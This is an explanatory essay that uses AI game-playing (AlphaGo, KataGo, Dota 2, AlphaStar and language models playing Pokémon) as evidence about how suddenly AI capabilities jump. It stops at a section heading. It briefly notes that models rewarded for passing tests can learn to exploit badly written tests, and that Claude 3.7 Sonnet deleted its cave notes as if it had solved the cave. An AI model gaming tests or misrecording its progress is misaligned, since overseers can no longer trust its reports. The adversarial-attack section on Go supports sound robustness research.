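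In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says the evidence that would change his mind includes examples of "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improve a system's performance. AlphaGo looks like one, but only within Go. Later language models are a better test because they handle a very wide range of tasks. Their basic design is fairly simple and one model can do many jobs, which fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture much better than Hanson's. But several companies build models of similar ability, as Hanson expected, and no single team has left the others far behind.

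### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump depends heavily on the measure. Beating a professional without a handicap is a yes-or-no measure, so any change in it is a jump. Progress looks much slower in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), published by AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence about technological progress. Grace estimates that programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987 and reached superhuman level in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. On that estimate, programs spent more than 30 years inside the human range, whereas Yudkowsky had joked that AI was about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". Both can be right, because the range from beginner to champion is very wide and a program can cross most of it slowly and the last part fast.

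Grace's study doesn't compare AlphaGo's gain with the earlier trend, but a rough comparison is possible. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once. In Silver and colleagues' 2016 tournament, the best earlier program, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1,929. AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with about one amateur rank, so AlphaGo was about 4.2 ranks ahead on one machine and 5.3 on many.

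The rate of progress before AlphaGo is much less certain. If programs climbed from the lowest beginner rank in 1987 to Crazy Stone's sixth amateur dan in 2015, they gained about 1.25 ranks per year. But the program Zen was already fifth dan in 2011, so the best programs gained only about one rank over the next four years.

| Rate before AlphaGo | AlphaGo on one machine | AlphaGo on many machines |
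|---|---|---|
| 1.25 ranks per year (1987–2015) | about 3 years of progress | about 4 years |
| 0.25 ranks per year (2011–2015) | about 17 years | about 21 years |

AI Impacts looks mainly for discontinuities of ten years or more, and AlphaGo meets that threshold with only one of the two baselines. The recent baseline seems more relevant because it covers programs of similar strength, though a rate based on two whole-number ranks is very imprecise. Even 21 years is small compared with the ten events in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* that each produced a robust jump of more than a century.

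AlphaGo's lead also came partly from greater computing power. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo's 2015 match used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. Spreading AlphaGo over many machines accounts for 250 points of its 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone. The rest isn't entirely due to a better algorithm either, since the single-machine version had eight GPUs and Crazy Stone had none. Other researchers had also started using neural networks for Go before AlphaGo. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* concludes that counting their programs would shrink the gap slightly without closing it.

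AlphaGo's later rating gains look surprisingly regular. The program gained 595 points in the five months between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and 1,119 in the next ten months. That is roughly 115 points per month in both periods, at least four times the long-run rate. Ratings from games between closely related programs may exaggerate the differences, but the pattern suggests a lasting increase in the rate of progress as well as a single leap. DeepMind achieved the second gain while reducing the playing hardware from 48 TPUs to four, so more computing power during matches can't explain it.

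Gradual progress in AI techniques doesn't guarantee gradual progress in performance. People often respond to the claim that AlphaGo was a jump by saying that it mostly combined existing techniques. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a good answer, that AlphaGo contained only a little innovation relative to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance.

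Chess shows that a famous victory is a poor guide to when progress was unusually fast. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 was at least as famous as AlphaGo's over Lee, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. These ratings come from a Swedish association that tests programs on standard hardware, so they leave out purpose-built machines like Deep Blue. The largest irregularity is a four-year jump in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program at the same time, and hardly anyone outside computer chess noticed it.

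### KataGo and the word "superhuman"

DeepMind (2017) called AlphaGo Zero "arguably the strongest Go player in history", and its rating supports this. The World Economic Forum (2017) gives Ke Jie's rating as about 3,700, nearly 1,500 points below AlphaGo Zero's. If both ratings are on the same scale, Ke Jie would win about one game in 5,000 against AlphaGo Zero.

That calculation treats strength as a single number, so a player who beats a stronger opponent should beat a weaker one even more easily. Grace makes the same assumption when she dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the previous version, so on this assumption it would beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the previous version would have beaten him more than 11% of the time. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents but fails against an opponent that has specifically looked for a program's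 weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, a free program that builds on AlphaGo Zero's methods and plays far better than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and rewarded the opponent only for beating it. Their first version won more than 99% of games when KataGo used no search, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at nearly superhuman strength. It won mainly by getting KataGo to end the game too early under a scoring rule meant for computers, and some Go players objected that this was a technicality.

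The next attack didn't depend on the scoring rule, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then quietly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. The attacking program otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs, although KataGo beats every human who plays normally. People can also learn the trick. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

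Patching this weakness has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, the second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against them respectively. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Go should be an easy case for defence, because the rules are fixed and the defender can generate unlimited practice games.

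Nobody outside DeepMind could run the same test on AlphaGo Zero, because the company never released it. But the ring attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, so AlphaGo Zero may well have shared the flaw. Silver and colleagues had already been surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn this capturing pattern early.

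Yudkowsky had compared people who thought they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see exploitable patterns in share prices. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". That phrase describes KataGo better than his original comparison does. "Superhuman" is accurate if it means that the program beats the best people in normal play, but such a program can still have weaknesses a person could exploit.

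This is both good and bad for safety. A very capable system that wins every ordinary game may still have flaws that let opponents beat it. But the same is true of a system that people rely on to guard something, since even after millions of practice games it can have a flaw that one amateur can learn to exploit.

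## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: what "beat the professionals" left out

On 11 August 2017, at the biggest Dota 2 tournament of the year, an OpenAI program beat Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion. Dota 2 is a fantasy battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. That evening Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that AI was a greater risk than North Korea, and many people read the warning as a comment on the match.

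GeekWire (2017), a Seattle technology site, quoted Elon Musk's posts the same day. He first celebrated the win, writing "OpenAI first ever to defeat world's best players in competitive eSports" and calling the game "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. He then thanked Microsoft for the computing power. Next he warned, "If you're not concerned about AI safety, you should be," and added, "Vastly more risk than North Korea." He attached a picture of a poster about machines winning in the end. In a later post, he argued that AI should be regulated, as governments regulate cars, planes, food and drugs.

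Neither the warning nor the call for regulation mentions the game. Musk put the two subjects side by side, and journalists connected them. Business Standard's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence much bigger danger than North Korea* (2017), citing another outlet, reported that his comments "were in reference to" OpenAI's victory. Sulleyman's *People are far more likely to be killed by artificial intelligence* (2017) also tied the warning to the match, and its headline turned a remark about risk into a claim about how people will probably die. The article does note that the poster is about gambling. Segarra's *Elon Musk* (2017), in Fortune, doesn't mention the game and gives North Korea's threat to Guam as the background.

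The journalists' reading was natural given the timing, but Musk had already called AI a "fundamental existential risk" in July, so he didn't get that view from the match. His celebratory post was the less accurate of the two, because professional Dota 2 is a contest between teams of five and the program had played one-on-one. OpenAI's own paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), dates the first AI victory over world champions at an esport to April 2019.

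### The one-on-one bot

The 2017 match was one-on-one, fought over a single lane of the map. Both sides played the same character, or "hero", Shadow Fiend, according to Mineski's *TI7* (2017). OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes these as "standard tournament rules", which is fair, because some tournaments include one-on-one games. But the format removes teamwork and most of the game's variety.

The bot learned by playing against copies of itself, with rewards for winning and for simpler things such as staying healthy. It received game data through a programming interface instead of reading the screen. People also helped it more than "learned from scratch" suggests. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the team listed a few dozen sets of items the bot could buy, chose one for the matches, and trained the opening manoeuvre separately. Two days before the match with Dendi, the newest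 version was losing a lot of health in the first wave of fighting. The team combined it with an older version that handled the opening, and finished 20 minutes before the next professional arrived.

The bot still beat Arteezy, one of the top players, 10–0 that week. It also beat Sumail, a leading one-on-one specialist, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. It had lost a game to another professional, Pajkatt, who bought a cheap healing item unusually early. The bot had never faced that choice in training, so OpenAI added it to the list.

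OpenAI then let visitors at the tournament try to beat it by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. They found three methods that worked:

- A player could lure the computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map as soon as they appeared. Dozens of them eventually followed the player, and the bot's tower fell by attrition.
- Two items made the player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill and a lead to build on.
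- Several very good amateurs killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

Only the last of these needed great skill. The bot was very good at the kind of duel it fought against copies of itself, but a player who refused that kind of duel could confuse it. KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, described above, has a similar cause.

The bot also went from barely beating a semi-professional tester in early July to beating top professionals a month later. It improved steadily over that period, and OpenAI called a graph of its skill rating "surprisingly linear". The skill gap between good players and champions is narrow enough that steady gains took the bot across it quickly. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, was impressed by the win but said only "maybe" when considering whether it advanced machine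 learning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, was more confident, telling the audience that it was a step towards systems that could learn messy real-world tasks "like being a surgeon".

### How OpenAI Five learned the team game

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the five-a-side game. It used five copies of one neural network, which had about 159 million parameters, and each copy controlled one hero. Each copy chose an action 7.5 times per second, or roughly 20,000 times in a typical game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

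With so many choices, a reward for winning says very little about which of them helped. Berner and colleagues therefore also rewarded progress that human players consider good, such as collecting gold or damaging a tower, using a table of values that they wrote at the start of the project. They then had to decide how much of one hero's reward to share with the others, which they controlled with a number τ that they called team spirit:

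reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the successful hero receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. OpenAI started with a low value so that each hero could learn which of its own actions worked, then raised it to 1 because the real goal is for the team to win.

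The program also had to account for rewards far in the future. The researchers measured this with a horizon, *H* = *T* / (1 − γ), where *T* is the time between actions and γ is the discount factor. DeepMind's Atari agent, DQN, had a horizon of under seven seconds, while OpenAI Five's reached 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. A reward one minute away kept about 93% of its value for OpenAI Five, compared with 0.01% for DQN. In a separate test, lengthening a skilled agent's horizon made it win more often, up to the longest values the team tried. This is evidence that trial and error could teach actions whose rewards come many minutes later.

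OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an existing method. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the network predicted, but limits how far one round of training can push it. OpenAI set the limit at 20%, so if the network had attacked with probability 0.10 and the attack went well, PPO would stop pushing the probability up at 0.12. This limit keeps one lucky game from undoing a strategy that took months to learn.

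OpenAI's main contribution was scale. Training used up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the network and more than 80,000 processor cores to run the games. It took 180 days spread over ten months.

### What the victory over OG involved

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Simple hand-written rules, not the network, determined what to buy, which abilities to improve and how to deliver items.

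The smaller pool of heroes simplified the game and also made it possible to calculate the best picks in the draft, when teams take turns choosing heroes before play begins. Good picks can decide a match. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the program's estimated chance of winning with each one. A drafting program then searched these estimates for the best pick. With 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion combinations, too many for this method. In the first game against OG, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. That estimate came from games the program played against itself, so the true effect against people is unknown. But OG had to draft from an unusually small pool against an opponent that had done so throughout its training.

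The limit on heroes may not have been fundamental. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. They also moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match, and it adapted with further training. But they never trained a champion-level agent on the full pool of heroes, so OpenAI Five's victory shows only that it could beat the champions at the restricted game.

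The program also got its information differently. Every fraction of a second, each copy received around 16,000 values describing everything its team could see, while a person sees one part of the map at a time and has to click to check the rest. Berner and colleagues were careful to exclude facts a human could not find out, and thought the remaining differences too small to bias the comparison much. They also report that the program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while a typical person takes about 250 to react to something they see.

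Those two reaction times are close only when the human player is already looking in the right place. If an enemy appears elsewhere on the map and the player needs an extra second to notice and move the view there, the player's total is 1.25 seconds, nearly six times the program's. The program reacts in 217 milliseconds wherever the enemy appears, for all five heroes at once.

The gap in practice time is far larger. In 2018 OpenAI said that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. At that rate, 180 days of training would amount to 32,400 years. A professional who plays ten hours a day, every day, for ten years gets 36,500 hours of practice, or just over four years of continuous play. OpenAI Five got better results than humans in the restricted game, but it learned more slowly, needing the practice of nearly 8,000 such careers.

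### How teams beat OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five had lost to professionals in 2018. Team Secret beat it two games to one in private, and it then lost both its games at that year's International, the tournament where the earlier bot had beaten Dendi. Four days before the event, OpenAI had replaced its special rule of several couriers per team with the normal single courier and removed some inputs that it called "cheating" observations in its change log.

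Up to the end of August 2018, every game that OpenAI Five won against strong teams ended within 32 minutes, and every game it lost took more than 35. Berner and colleagues explain that early versions preferred large group fights to gathering resources. If opponents avoided those fights, the program fell behind and couldn't recover. The difference in length is partly because human teams often surrendered and the program never did. Still, the weakness seems to have faded with training. In October OpenAI Five won two games of over 48 minutes against a professional team, and later versions gathered resources when they were behind.

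After beating OG, OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Excluding these games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). Twenty-nine teams beat the program a total of 42 times.

This is much better evidence of general skill than two games against OG, because thousands of teams had a chance to try odd strategies. It doesn't prove that the program had no serious flaw, since the attackers who found KataGo's flaw had far longer to look than any team had here. During the 2018 tournament, gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that people should be able to adapt within a game in a way that OpenAI Five could not, citing the one-on-one bot, which lost badly once people had practised against it. The public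 had only four days for such practice.

OpenAI then found that the agent that had beaten the world champions was far from the best it could train. It trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the earlier agent. The victory over OG therefore marked the point where OpenAI's agents overtook the best human players, and the agents continued to improve after that.

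### AlphaStar and the dispute over speed

While OpenAI worked on Dota 2, DeepMind was training AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds a base and commands an army. On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each.

The conditions favoured AlphaStar in several ways. All the games used one map and one of the three playable races, Protoss, which was not TLO's usual race. The professionals faced a different AlphaStar agent in each game, so they could not learn an opponent's habits. The agents could perceive every visible unit on the map without moving the camera, whereas a human player constantly has to choose where to look.

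During the announcement, MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera. He repeatedly sent a small force to attack its base, and AlphaStar's army kept turning back to defend. The new version had trained for only seven days, though DeepMind reported that it was about as strong as the others in internal tests. One game isn't enough to tell whether the camera, the short training or MaNa's tactic was responsible.

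The dispute over speed was harder to settle. The average speeds DeepMind reported were misleading evidence that AlphaStar won by making better decisions. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, but TLO's keyboard settings inflated his figure by repeating a command many times while he held down a key. AlphaStar's average also did not show its bursts of speed. DeepMind's team said they had allowed up to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, and 300 over a full minute. An agent could therefore make 50 actions in a five-second battle and still have 250 left for the other 55 seconds. Nearly all of AlphaStar's actions in a burst could be precise and useful, whereas a human's fastest bursts include many repeated or misplaced clicks.

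AI Impacts examined the dispute in a later 2019 article on how hard it is to compare AlphaStar with humans. It judged the critics mostly right that AlphaStar had controlled its units with more speed and accuracy than any person could, and that this explained its wins. But it found the size of the effect very hard to establish. A fair comparison would have to account for the accuracy of each click, the difference between actions in and out of battle, and the attention a person gives to the camera, and no single number measures all three.

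DeepMind changed the interface for the version it described in *Nature* that October. This AlphaStar saw detail only through a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. That limit is less than half the old one, though the two count actions slightly differently. DeepMind entered the program anonymously on the public ladder, where it played all three races. It reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

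The second result got less attention than the first, but it is better evidence of strategic skill because AlphaStar achieved it under tighter limits, with more races and maps, and against opponents who didn't know they were playing a program. It is also more modest, since a rank in the top 0.2% does not mean that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals.

AlphaStar also depended more on people than OpenAI Five did. It first learned to imitate human games, and its later training used statistics from them, such as the order in which players construct buildings. DeepMind then trained it in a league where some agents were trained to beat particular others. A program that plays only its latest self forgets how to beat older strategies, a problem that Berner and colleagues also describe, and the league was meant to solve it. OpenAI used a simpler solution, playing 20% of training games against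 past versions.

Whether an interface is fair depends on what the result is meant to show. To show that a program plans better than people, developers need to remove its advantages in speed and vision. (More recently, some harnesses have given language models an advantage by pausing the game while the model computes its next move.) Matching human limits would be a mistake when assessing danger, because a program that breaks into computers doesn't need to move a camera or click at human speed, and its speed is part of the threat. AlphaStar's 5–0 wins over TLO and MaNa were therefore weak evidence of superior strategy but good evidence that a machine with ordinary tactics and very fast, precise control can beat experts.

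### From Dota to language models

OpenAI switched OpenAI Five off nine days after the match with OG. Nobody could have used its network for surgery or anything else outside Dota 2, but the methods were easier to reuse. OpenAI also used its training platform, Rapid, to teach a robot to handle objects. Berner and colleagues made a narrower prediction than Brockman's. They expected the approach to work in any two-sided contest that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, which excludes surgery and most jobs.

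PPO spread much further than that prediction suggests, because researchers found new sources of reward. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict those rankings, and its predictions replaced the game score. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a close relative of PPO, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and computer programs that passed their tests.

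These models have already learned basic skills from huge amounts of text, so they don't need thousands of years of practice to discover them. Reinforcement learning makes them better at using those skills to reach a goal. But a model rewarded for passing tests can also learn to exploit a badly written test, much as an earlier agent exploited the bug in Q\*bert.

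## Language models playing Pokémon, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, began streaming Claude's attempts to finish Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy adventure. Independent developers soon set up similar streams for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. By October 2026 models from all three companies had finished a Pokémon game. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first, in May 2025, using a harness whose developer kept changing it during the run. The Claude models, which had a simpler harness, first finished a game a year later.

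### Why Pokémon became a showcase

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical versions of one game. The player walks around a fictional region, catches creatures and trains them for turn-based fights. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight "gym leaders", then passes through a cave called Victory Road and fights four strong opponents called the Elite Four, followed by a final champion. An average person needs about 26 hours to finish Red, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong that has followed language models' Pokémon runs since 2025.

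The technology news site The Information reported that David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the stream, wanted to see how Claude performed on a long solo project. An early model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, could not get the game going. After that, the badges gave Hershey and his audience an obvious measure of progress. Most of the game pauses until the player acts, so a model that needs many seconds for each decision can still play.

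Mazes and memory are the hard parts of Pokémon for language models. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (Bradshaw and a friend, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 searched for weeks in Silph Co., an office building with many floors where the player needs a key card that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. The model kept passing over objects on the ground, although the harness labelled them, and it lost track of which floors it had checked. It took just over 50,000 steps there, more than in the whole game up to that point, before it picked up the card on one visit for no obvious reason.

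### One turn of play

A Pokémon harness runs the game in an emulator and repeats a short loop thousands of times. Hershey published a simple version of his as a teaching example. Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), describes this version, several others and one that Hu built. A typical turn goes like this:

1. The harness takes a screenshot. Most harnesses also read facts directly from the game's memory, such as the player's coordinates, money, badges and team.
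2. The harness sends all of this to the model, together with the model's notes and a record of recent turns.
3. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a tool call, which is a structured request to the harness. It might ask for "up" five times to walk down a corridor, or "A" five times to get through a conversation.
4. The harness presses the buttons, waits until the picture settles and takes the next screenshot.

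The record of past turns soon becomes too long for the model to use well. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that once the record grew far beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Hu's harness avoids this by having the model summarise its progress every 20 turns, then deleting the full record and keeping only the summary and the notes.

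A model's notes can help it for a long time or ruin its run. Early in Hu's run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 walked into a ledge it could not climb, found a gap further along and noted that players can only cross ledges downwards. It never tried to climb one again. A small model that Hu tested earlier noted that all movement directions fail, then trusted that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet deliberately letting its whole team faint to get out of a cave called Mt. Moon. The game moved it to a nearby town, and Claude deleted its notes on the cave as if it had found the way through.

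Hu responded to the bad note by adding an instruction that notes are only guesses. Many of the rules and tools in a harness are added in a similar way, after a person watches the model fail and works out why. That person's insight then becomes part of the system.

### The main runs

The table lists the best-known runs. Most of the times and step counts come from Google's technical report, the LessWrong thread, Bradshaw and his friend, and *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026). FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red that takes an average person about 30 hours.

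| Date | Model and game | Progress | Time or steps | Harness and human changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | 3 badges | About 35,000 actions; a public run stopped after over 200,000 | Screenshots, data from game memory, navigation tool, notes |
| March–May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Finished | 813 hours, about 106,500 actions | Screen contents as text, specialist helpers; developer changed it during the run |
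| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (newer version), Blue | Finished | 406.5 hours, 36,801 actions | Final version of the same harness, with no changes |
| From May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Red | 3 badges | About 380 hours and 54,000 actions by mid-2025 | Simple harness with one notes file |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI o3, Red | Finished | About 388 hours, 18,000 actions | Elaborate custom harness |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | Finished | 6,470 steps | Custom harness |
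| Until early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Stuck in Victory Road | At least 199,000 steps to get there | Simple harness with notes |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there | Simple harness with notes |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Finished | 325 hours | Developer added zoom, stored screenshots and longer button sequences before the run |
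| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5, FireRed | Finished | About 51 hours | Elaborate harness |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Finished | Just over 50 hours | Screenshots only, according to Anthropic |

Other models finished later games in the series. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had completed Pokémon Crystal, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had each completed Crystal, Emerald or both. Karten and colleagues noted in March 2026 that no open-source model had finished any of these games.

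Opus 4.7 succeeded largely because it got through Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Bradshaw and his friend write that Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, then stayed stuck for months. Opus 4.7 could see the switches. A reader who had followed the stream disagreed about the cause, arguing that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking tile but took it for an item or decoration, which would make the problem mainly a failure of reasoning. On either account, a single weakness kept the earlier models from finishing the game, and Bradshaw and his friend did not consider overcoming it "a big leap".

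By step count, the larger improvement came one model earlier, with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., 50,000 to get through it, 8,000 in a wildlife park called the Safari Zone and 112,000 in a mansion full of switches and barriers, for a total of 199,000. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000. Silph Co. and the mansion account for over 80% of Opus 4.5's total, so most of the gain came from no longer getting stuck in them. Anyone who checked only whether Claude had finished the game would have missed this big improvement in play.

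Completion time fell from 325 hours for Opus 4.7 to about 50 for Fable 5, or from 12.5 times as long as an average person takes to about 1.7 times. This looks even more like a jump, but no Claude model before Opus 4.7 had finished a Pokémon game, so there is no earlier trend in completion times for comparison. The two runs also used different games and harnesses, and completion time depends on how fast a company's computers run the model as well as on how well it plays.

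### Separating the model from the harness

In April 2025 Gemini had five badges and Claude had three, and some people concluded that Gemini was the better player. Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, explained that the comparison didn't work because Hershey and Joel Zhang, the independent developer of the Gemini stream, had built their harnesses separately, and Zhang was still adjusting his as Gemini played. By the end, his instructions to Gemini included a reminder to use the "surf" ability when a long route crossed water.

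Google's report discloses this help. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to interpret the Game Boy's pixels, so the harness read the game's memory and translated the screen into text. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. The run was therefore poor evidence of visual ability, because Gemini got nearly all its information about the screen from the harness's text.

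Other parts of that harness are harder to credit to either Gemini or Zhang alone. Gemini could call two specialist helpers, one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles. Both were copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with their own instructions, and the path helper sometimes found routes of up to 150 actions. The model did the reasoning that produced these routes, but Zhang had recognised that these two problems needed separate attention.

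Gemini's second run showed that it could finish the game without anyone repairing the harness along the way, which the first run had left open. The second run took half as long as the first, but it also used a newer version of the model, so the difference doesn't show how much the finished harness helped.

To isolate the harness's share, researchers have to change the harness while keeping the model the same. Karten and colleagues did this with the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, which they divided into 15 milestones. The game ran in real time, so slow decisions cost time. They report these results:

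- Leading models with no harness completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations.
- The same models in general-purpose harnesses made for programming, such as Claude Code, struggled to keep track of where they were in the game.
- With a harness built for Pokémon, which included a route-finding program and separate helpers for battles and puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash completed the route in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average.

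An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best human player took 18 minutes.

The 0% result is unsurprising, because a person who forgot everything between button presses wouldn't get far either. It shows that the task requires memory and a way to plan, but not how well a model plays once it has them. The result for programming harnesses is more informative because those harnesses do provide memory and tools. They evidently don't provide the right kind for thousands of steps through a game world, so even a good harness may not work for a different task.

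Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed also makes a large difference. In Karten and colleagues' harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the route too, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark for language model agents in video games, ran 12 models on Pokémon Red three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9, while the six small open models all scored zero. One of these, Llama 3B, still scored zero with a module for planning, a module for reflecting on past actions, or both.

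A harness therefore can't make up for a model that is too weak, and in early 2026 a strong model without one made no progress. Because each depends on the other, no fixed share of a result can be credited to the harness. It is more useful to ask how much help a model needs to reach a given point, and that amount has fallen. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue again without the map, the path and puzzle helpers or the precalculated data on where it could walk, although it could write its own programs to find routes. Hershey removed a second copy of Claude that had acted as a critic, along with hints about how to interpret the picture. However, he also added tools for Opus 4.7, and nobody has reported testing the older Claude models with them.

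### Fable 5 and the remembered walkthrough

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the strongest claim that a model could play with less help. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools, but Fable 5 finished it with what the company called "a minimal, vision-only harness". Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* contrasts this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had needed an overlay on the picture to make sense of the game's world. Fable 5 also finished about an hour faster than GPT-5.5, which had used an elaborate harness.

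Anthropic published only short, edited videos of the run, not the code, step count or number of attempts. Hu tried to check the claim by building a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, the harness showed the model one screenshot along with the model's notes and summaries, and the model could press buttons and rewrite the notes. The harness provided no map or data from the game's memory. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, which didn't pause while the model worked. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and Hu stopped at 2,000 turns.

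This is good evidence that Fable 5 can play from screenshots, but weaker evidence that it can finish the game that way. Hu calls finishing a question of budget, not capability, but early progress in a Pokémon game is a poor predictor of later progress. Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co. in 29,000 steps and then needed another 162,000 for two buildings. Hu also names Silph Co. and Victory Road as places where Fable 5's pace might not hold.

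Hu then read the model's reasoning and found that it described events before they happened. Just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and start a fight. It also wrote down an errand, including the city to visit and the person to talk to, 141 turns before the game assigned it. Hu had instructed the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (August 2026), Hu reported that the model's memory of that later game was just as complete.

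Contamination of this kind affects every run in the table. Bradshaw and his friend write that an early Claude model had failed to get past one city, and that the first Gemini run succeeded simply because Gemini remembered that a tree blocking the way out could be cut down. Later Claude models recalled the rough location of cave exits and important items. Some of the discussion on the LessWrong thread also suggests that records of earlier AI runs had entered Fable 5's training data, but there isn't enough information to tell.

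Remembered knowledge can't explain everything, though. The models knew the plot much better than the puzzles. Opus 4.7 could recall that Silph Co.'s key card was on the fifth floor, but it took most of a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left. Memory sometimes made play worse. Later Pokémon games give healing centres red roofs and shops blue ones, so models playing Red repeatedly mistook a blue-roofed healing centre for a shop. According to Google's report, Gemini seemed to make fewer false claims about the game when Zhang told it to act like a complete beginner.

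Finishing Pokémon therefore shows that a model can carry out a long plan it largely knew beforehand, while solving the local problems itself. Many office tasks are like this, and some harmful tasks may be too, because attackers also follow published methods. These runs are a poor test of how well a model explores an unknown world.

### The Jev run: who played the game?

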